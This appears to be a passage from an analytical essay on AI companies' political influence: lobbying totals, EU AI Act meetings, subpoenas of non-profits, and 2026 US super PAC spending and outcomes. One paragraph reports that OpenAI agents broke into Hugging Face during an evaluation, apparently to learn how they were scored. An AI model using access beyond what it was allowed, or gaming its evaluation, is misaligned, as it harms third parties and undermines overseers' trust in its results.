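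A company that spends $1 million lobbying Congress, $400,000 lobbying assistant secretaries at the Commerce Department, and $700,000 lobbying on a bill in Sacramento would report $1.4 million under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition. Under the tax code's definition it would report $1.7 million, because that definition includes state lobbying but excludes lobbying of assistant secretaries. If two companies spent these same amounts but used different definitions, a reader could easily conclude that one had lobbied more than the other.

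The watchdog POGO put the third-quarter lobbying total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but the amounts on the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have counted separate reports from outside lobbying firms. Infobae also attributes this difference to the methods, but that doesn't explain it, since adding the same three amounts should give the same total under any method.

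Even a perfect total of lobbying spending would not show what the money achieved. As Exame (2026) notes, a declared expense does not prove that a company got the outcome it wanted, and the subject listed on a form does not show whether the company supported or opposed a given clause. Companies also don't divide their spending by subject. Meta's $6 million for the spring covered child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, so the amount that concerned frontier models is unknown.

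Lobbying outcomes don't closely follow spending. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it that took its models offline. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* notes that AI companies also failed to persuade Congress to bar state AI rules. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues in Washington for up to four years and found only a weak link between each side's resources and the result. The side defending the existing policy had a large advantage. The AI industry has no federal safety statute, so keeping it that way may be the most useful result of its lobbying, and researchers would have no legislative text to trace back to the lobbyists.

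Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), says the companies that lobby want a government industrial policy that supports them as much as they want to deter regulation. The federal lobbying totals exclude spending by super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections.

Comparing drafts with lobbying papers gives better evidence of influence than spending does. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the European Commission's proposed changes to data protection law with what companies had requested. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, had asked the Commission to strengthen "legitimate interest" as a ground for training AI on personal data without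 asking people first, and the Commission proposed an article that does so. Another article matches less closely. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed letting them refuse requests that abuse the right of access. The German government had also lobbied for the change, so Google's paper may have had little to do with it.

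### Private meetings and a public accord

The 2023 negotiations over the AI Act are the best-documented case of developers' access to lawmakers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year by mid-October, including 185 with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI: 84 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Parliament's busiest month for these meetings was March, when its negotiators proposed to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

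These counts come from campaigners who want less corporate lobbying, and they depend on what politicians chose to register. They also measure opportunities to influence officials rather than actual influence. Some of the companies' papers, which the campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests, are more revealing. Meta sent national governments a 134-page document in four columns, laid out like the negotiators' working text. The first three columns gave the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The fourth, which the negotiators used for the agreed draft, contained "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of articles. An overworked official could copy from it directly. In 2006, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff described this kind of lobbying as a subsidy, because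 it does legislators' work for them.

Microsoft also seems to have known about the talks before the public did. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, it responded to a proposal for stricter rules for the most capable models, which the press first reported on 17 October. Civil society groups that learned of it from the newspapers had four fewer days to respond.

In Europe, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the French developer Mistral AI when he helped to organise an open letter against heavy regulation, which 150 companies signed. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for foundation models, the broad models that other AI products run on. The European Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting over their resistance.

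*Byte by byte* came out before the deal of December 2023, so one has to compare its evidence with the finished Act.

| What companies asked for in 2023 | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Regulate risky uses of AI, not the underlying models (Microsoft, OpenAI) | Developers of general-purpose models have duties of their own |
| Cover only the most capable models (Microsoft) | Safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk; documentation and copyright duties reach further |
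| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, but the Act does not make them hire outsiders |
| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | Developers must publish a summary of their training content |

Although industry held 84 of the 97 meetings, the companies lost on the first and last requests. They got much of what they wanted on the other two. The question of outside experts then moved to the Code of Practice, whose drafters met developers in separate workshops but still restored external evaluation.

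Company leaders may also gain access through an official appointment. In 2026 the Commission created the post of AI envoy and gave it to Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. He also sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. Four campaign groups wrote to the Commission in June about possible conflicts of interest. They had received no reply by 10 September, when the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to answer them, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). One of the groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, says that Snabe also owns millions of euros of shares in AI companies.

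The Ombudsman's inquiry does not itself establish that the groups' complaint is justified, and the complaint is about Snabe's interests rather than any decision he influenced. None of the three companies is a frontier developer, though all could gain from a boom in AI. Someone who has run large businesses may also know a lot about how they adopt AI. The Commission could have made that case in June, and its silence is a failure of accountability whatever the Ombudsman concludes.

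In Washington, executives have had even closer access to decision-makers. Issue One reports that the administration appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to an AI advisory council alongside the heads of Nvidia and Oracle. It also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. If so, the two men avoided public questioning by elected politicians.

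The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gave the public no formal role. Six companies promised internal controls, board supervision and external audits, and President Trump called the deal "morally binding", Infobae reports. Published accounts mention no draft for public comment and no vote in Congress. Neither was legally necessary, because the companies' promises were voluntary. A federal agency would have needed authority from Congress and a round of public comment to impose the same duties by regulation.

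In July 2023 the Biden administration announced similar voluntary commitments that it had negotiated with seven companies, including testing by outsiders before release. The argument for such deals is that they are faster than legislation, since Congress has debated AI for years without passing a frontier safety law. OpenAI reported lobbying the White House on safety oversight in the same quarter as the 2026 accord, but did not state in its filing whether they discussed the accord. Members of Congress could still hold hearings on the accord, ask to see the auditors' reports or write its terms into a statute. Until they do, citizens who think the promised controls are too weak have nowhere to send their objections.

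### Who knows what a model can do

Lawmakers often have to rely on AI companies to tell them how dangerous the companies' own products are. Outsiders can usually try only the version of a frontier model that is on sale, whereas a legislator can visit a chemical plant and independent laboratories can test a sample from the river. Only the developer knows how the model behaved before engineers added safeguards, which tests it nearly failed, and what its staff are running internally. Congress also has less expertise of its own than it did before it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

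Developers can mislead legislators without saying anything false. Suppose developers release 100 models but test only 50 for a dangerous capability. The tests find a serious problem in 20 models and none in 30, and the developers publish only the 30 reassuring results. Of the 70 models with no published result, 50 were never tested and 20 were found to have a serious problem, but a legislator cannot tell which are which.

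A law could require a test of every model but still leave publication to the developer. If the problem is equally common in the other models, 60 results will be reassuring and 40 will not. Withholding a result then reveals that it was bad, because only developers with bad results have a reason to withhold them. Economists have known this principle since the early 1980s. The inference works only if the test is fair, and a developer that designs its own test can choose an easy one.

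Disclosure laws partly address developers' control of information. Under California's SB 53, large developers must say in the report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries cover even models that no customer has seen, but the public records law does not apply to them, so officials will know more while rights groups and journalists will still have to rely on what developers publish.

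Outside evaluators can check a company's account of events as well as its tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public found out partly because the victim was another company with its own reasons to speak. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely culprits four days later, according to OpenAI's incident report. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, then published its own investigation, which concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. That is a different problem from a model simply trying to steal the answers. If the accident had stayed inside one company, there might have been no independent account of it.

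Evaluators normally need a developer's permission to test its models. The company can limit their time and restrict what they publish, and an evaluator that embarrasses it may not get the next contract. If audits were mandatory, the company could not refuse them, but it could still choose a friendly auditor unless the law also set standards for independence.

Employees are the other main source of information. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause putting them at risk should not have been there. SB 53 now protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but its main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another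 team who came across a problem by chance would have less protection.

### Money and subpoenas for civil society

Policymakers who distrust companies' evidence often turn to think tanks and non-profits, but developers fund many of these too. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, describes a letter to members of the European Parliament about an earlier technology law. The letter listed small businesses as signatories, but when journalists contacted them, most did not remember signing it. The Connected Commerce Council, a group run by a lobbying firm, had sent the letter, and Google funded the council's European work. The council told SOMO that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website.

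A funder doesn't necessarily dictate a think tank's results. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives money from several technology companies, called the suggestion that funders do so "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said that it had sometimes criticised its donors. A dispute over the AI Act offers some support for both views. The foundation's Center for Data Innovation claimed that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose work the estimate drew on, objected that it applied to all AI a cost meant only for high-risk systems whose makers had no safeguards in place. Their think tank also had developers among its paying members, so readers learned more by checking the arithmetic than by checking the funders.

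Grants can also discourage groups from speaking out. In December 2025 OpenAI's foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American non-profits. Most of the recipients did community work rather than AI policy, and no one has shown that any of them softened its views. But a small charity that hopes for a second grant has a reason to stay out of disputes about OpenAI. Organisations that refuse developers' money usually depend on foundations, some of which have strong opinions about AI risk.

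OpenAI's subpoenas were a more direct form of pressure. Elon Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from changing its corporate structure, and in 2025 the company used that case to demand documents from groups that had criticised it. That October, NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas. One was Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home in August, while legislators were still debating the bill, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog with a tiny staff, said the company had asked for his group's communications with journalists and congressional offices about the restructuring. He later found that insurers would not cover the group.

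OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding and directing the organisations that supported him. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly disagreed with the company, writing that the affair "doesn't seem great".

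Kwon's explanation is reasonable for a question about Encode's donors, since Encode had chosen to enter the case. It does not explain why the company needed messages with legislators about a safety bill, or why the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief, should hand over its contacts with reporters. Whatever OpenAI intended, a large company can absorb the legal costs of such demands, while a small group could lose months of work to them. SB 53 still became law, but it is much harder to tell whether the demands will discourage whistleblowers from writing to campaign groups.

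### The case for letting developers in

Developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which the main trade groups opposed. It has also argued for tighter export controls on advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, has lobbied against those controls. One of the largest spenders has backed a state safety law and written a federal bill of its own, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action overstated the case when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Rivals also have a motive to expose weaknesses in each other's arguments, and legislators can ask one company's engineers to check another's claims.

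A company that asks for regulation may sincerely want it and also benefit from it. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. At about the same time, OpenAI was telling European officials that it needed "flexibility", according to a Dutch member of the European Parliament who met its lobbyists. The two positions are compatible, but a licensing requirement also keeps out competitors who can't afford a licence. Legislators can limit that advantage by exempting small firms from the most expensive duties, as California did.

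Competition between AI developers protects the public least on issues where the developers agree. They may disagree about chip exports or open models but still share an interest in keeping test results private, or in a federal law that replaces stricter state ones. Anthropic's federal bill, for example, would override some state rules. A proposal that every developer supports therefore needs more outside scrutiny, unless civil society groups with no stake in it also support it.

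The strongest argument for giving developers access to officials is their expertise. A draft rule might require developers to report every attempt to break into their systems within 24 hours. An engineer could point out that automated scans produce tens of thousands of failed attempts a day, and propose reporting only those that got past a first line of defence. Officials should accept the change because it would help them find the serious cases, but they do not need a private meeting to hear it. If the engineer submits the proposal in writing and officials publish it, a rival company or a university security team can say whether the cut-off is in the right place.

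## Election spending by AI companies and investors in the United States in 2026

Developers and investors who dislike a rule can also try to elect different lawmakers. In 2026, two networks of political committees, both funded largely from the AI industry, spent tens of millions of dollars on US congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would override stricter state laws, while its rival, Public First, wanted more oversight of developers.

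### How a super PAC network works

Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. They must not coordinate with candidates and must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Much of their spending counts as independent expenditure, meaning advertisements, leaflets and text messages that urge people to vote for or against a named candidate.

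Each AI network has a main committee and two affiliates, one for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Public First has Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. A Democrat in Illinois and a Republican in Georgia could each get a leaflet from a committee that seems to be on their side, without learning that the same donors paid for both.

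Each network also has a non-profit, called a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code, that does not have to name its donors. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, such a group must leave a record if it buys federal campaign advertisements or gives to a super PAC. But suppose an investor gives $5 million to Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, which passes it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. A voter who looks up the PAC will find the non-profit's name but not the investor's.

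By the end of September, Public First Action, whose donors are mostly secret, had supplied about 80% of the money raised by its two affiliated PACs. It gave $15.4 million of the $20.7 million raised by Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and $7.9 million of the $8.4 million raised by Defending Our Values, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called this secrecy ironic, since the group campaigns for AI companies to be more open.

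Leading the Future's main committee names its largest donors. But in May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center announced a complaint to the FEC alleging that Leading the Future's affiliates Think Big and American Mission had used shell companies to conceal how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

Donors can also remain undisclosed if a committee starts late enough. Building the Future, a fourth Leading the Future committee, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million on one Senate candidate. On 1 December, Transformer still listed no donors for it because the available figures on its income ended on 30 September.

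### Two networks and their accounts

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to support its allies and attack its critics. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm holds a large stake in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the political groups.

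Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. It supports transparency requirements for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes a federal override of state AI laws. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million of his own to the main super PAC.

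Anthropic's total contribution is uncertain. On 30 June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had given nothing beyond the first $20 million. In September, Scripps News attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic. The company may have given more over the summer, or one report may be wrong, and there is no public donor list to check. Anthropic also reportedly barred the non-profit from using its money on elections. That condition has limited effect if the non-profit can spend Anthropic's money on its other work and other donations on campaigns.

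Published totals for both networks vary widely because they count different things.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, as the network announced | More than $140 million by April | $80 million by June |
| Raised from outside donors, in federal filings | About $76 million | Unknown, because the non-profit does not name its donors |
| Total midterm spending, as Bloomberg reported | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
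| Independent expenditure in federal races, from filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |

NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee's FEC filing for that period shows $50.3 million; the larger figure included affiliated super PACs and non-profits. By April the network had announced more than $140 million, which Bloomberg later described as "committed", so it may have included money promised but not yet received. The Brockmans had planned to give a second $25 million but cancelled after many OpenAI employees objected.

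Adding the committees' fundraising together can also overstate the total. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's combined fundraising at $80.8 million, but that counts $5 million twice, because the main committee raised it and then passed it to Think Big. Outside donors had given about $76 million.

The filings are the best evidence of what the networks spent on federal candidates, but they omit other political work. An FEC total for congressional races would not include the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida. Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, for Congress. Staff costs and general advertising about AI policy can also account for part of the difference.

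Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, more than either network, and Fairshake spent $166 million, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a former software engineer who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Bores ran in 2026 for an open seat in Congress representing part of Manhattan, in a district so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the election.

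Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him. Some reports put that figure at $13.2 million, as does Citation Needed's *Public First*, which used older data. A super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen also spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). Another, backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million supporting Bores's rival Micah Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Together, the four groups spent about $35 million on the primary.

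Although Bores had become a target because of his AI law, some of Think Big's best-known advertisements attacked him over immigration. They accused him of profiting from work that his former employer, the data company Palantir, did for the US immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, backed Leading the Future.

The networks' advertisements elsewhere often had just as little to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat backed by Think Big for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs", and another that used a compliment from President Trump to promote a Utah Republican backed by Defending Our Values. Viewers could not have told from either advertisement what the donors wanted Congress to do.

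On 23 June, Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, while Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 11% (City & State, 2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act but did not attract the same attacks as Bores (WYSU, 2026). The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Hochul had also endorsed Lasher. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Manhattan Democrats wanted the law.

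Bores's loss is weak evidence that the attacks worked. He lost by about four points, and Think Big's campaign may have lost him that many votes. But the campaign also made him nationally known as the AI industry's enemy and brought him almost twice as much money in support as Think Big spent against him. Some observers thought it helped him overall.

### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when Bloomberg published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 (59%) had won. The count covers only candidates the networks supported, so it does not include Bores's defeat as a success for Leading the Future.

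These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a committee can win often by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. On average, about 43 of the 48 would win even if the network's spending had no effect. If the spending raised the weaker candidates' chances to 60%, it would add an average of 0.8 wins, too few to distinguish from luck.

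Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. By late October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and only 31% of that went to competitive races. These figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In Oklahoma, both networks supported Kevin Hern, the front-runner for the Republican Senate nomination, so a win for him could not show which network's policy voters preferred.

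Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED. The largest loss was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Early reports put the network's spending on her at $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and later filings put it at $5.2 million. Two Republican House candidates the network backed, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

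Public First also lost some expensive races. In Florida, its Republican affiliate spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 against one of his primary opponents. Singer won the nomination but lost in November to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported in his primary. Public First did help elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both know state AI laws in detail and will join a Congress that is considering whether to override those laws.

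Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported, won in Florida but endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### What voters told pollsters

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. In CBS's exit poll, more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

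Voters set a low bar for calling an issue a "major factor". Roughly nine in ten said government corruption was one, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, CBS News (2026) reported. AI and data centres were well behind both, at 56%. When NBC asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six options, 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy (Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, 2026). AI was not an option, so the results don't show how many voters would have chosen it.

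A question about data centres also does not separate voters who worry about electricity bills from those who worry about dangerous models. A CNBC survey before the election asked more directly about frontier AI. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. The question did not specify what the rules should contain.

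### Did voters overrule the money?

In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) interpret the election as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republicans. Some donors, including the Brockmans, had already pulled back. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give to it again.

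But this was a bad election for Republicans generally. Trump's approval rating was 38% in early exit polls, and roughly three-quarters of voters were dissatisfied with the country's direction. Graham might have lost even if nobody in South Carolina had thought about AI. The Intercept also found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so voters in November had little AI-funded campaigning to reject.

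AI groups spent about $78.5 million on federal candidates up to 20 October, 74% of it on primaries, according to CNBC. (The amounts CNBC lists for the two sides add up to only $73 million, so its total may include other groups.) Leading the Future thought it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI, according to TechCrunch, as relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

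Research on campaigns supports that choice. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) estimated from 49 field experiments that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. Much of this research tested doorstep visits, phone calls and mail, so the findings are less certain for television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising affected election results, with larger effects in races for lower offices than for president.

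The Montana race gives some support to both readings. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $877,000 on advertisements for Flint, who beat Al Olszewski in the primary by 30 points. Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that no grassroots candidate could compete with that kind of money. Flint also had Trump's endorsement, so the advertisements cannot account for the whole margin. Voters rejected Flint in November, but by then they could no longer choose Olszewski.

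Campaign spending may have its largest effect on legislators who never become targets. Before the New York primary, Bores warned that the spending against him would deter others in state legislatures and Congress (Newsday, 2026). If ten legislators decided against writing strict AI bills after seeing what happened to Bores, an $8 million campaign would have prevented ten bills, and no filing would record them. In the "iceberg" model of the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013), a group gains influence by threatening to fund a politician's opponents, and does not have to spend the money if the threat works.

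There is some evidence that outside spending affects policy. About half the states had banned independent corporate spending on elections before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision ended such bans in 2010. Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021) found that these states then adopted more policies that favoured corporations, compared with states that had never had a ban. They found no similar change on policies that mattered little to corporations. The study doesn't show whether policy changed because legislators feared attack or because voters elected friendlier ones, but it is stronger evidence than a list of election wins and losses.

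Election spending has deterred lawmakers from regulating frontier AI only partly, if at all. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors less than three months after Bores lost. Public First has also shown that it will spend heavily to defend a legislator under attack, though that legislator would then depend on AI money from another source. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be more afraid of opposing voters than of pro-AI spending.

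Both readings are partly right. Public hostility had made industry support less useful by the autumn, but the networks had already influenced some of the choices voters got. Their effect on Congress's agenda is uncertain. The Senate's 60-vote threshold helps Leading the Future because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. Researchers could learn more by comparing the bills and votes of legislators who received this money with those of similar legislators who did not.

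### What a vote can convey

Elections are more inclusive than assemblies or consultations because nearly every adult citizen may vote. The winners can also make law. But each vote gives very little information about the voter's views. Suppose people disagree on whether to license frontier models, require audits, publish incident reports and keep state laws in force. Those four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and two candidates can offer at most two of them. Voters must also weigh everything else the candidates stand for.

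According to Habermas, public argument gives a vote some of the meaning it lacks on its own. Super PACs could contribute to that argument by stating what they want and why. An advertisement about drug prices, paid for by donors who care about AI law, undermines it by giving opponents no reason to answer the donors' views on AI and voters no way to judge them. Secret donations also make it harder to find out who the donors are.

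The rivalry between the networks widens the debate, since they disagree about state laws and how much developers should disclose. But wealthy people in the industry largely decided which disagreements received this much money. Bloomberg describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". No network of comparable size campaigned for the pause that 52% of registered voters favoured in CNBC's survey. Guardrails Alliance, a group more critical of AI, spent just over $2 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. A contest between two sets of large donors does not meet Cohen's condition of substantive equality, even if both sides spend the same amount.

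Public funding might reduce the imbalance, though candidates for Congress get no matching funds. In New York City, which matches small donations to local candidates with public money, super PACs spent $46 million on the 2025 primary and mostly failed, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). Citizens Union campaigns on the issue, and other factors also helped the winners, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

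Voters can at least hold the winners to what they said about AI, but this is harder when their statements are vague. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support from Think Big, says he wants "federal guardrails" for AI. If a bill to override state AI laws reaches the House, he could vote either way without contradicting that statement, because both supporters and opponents of such a bill could say they want federal guardrails.
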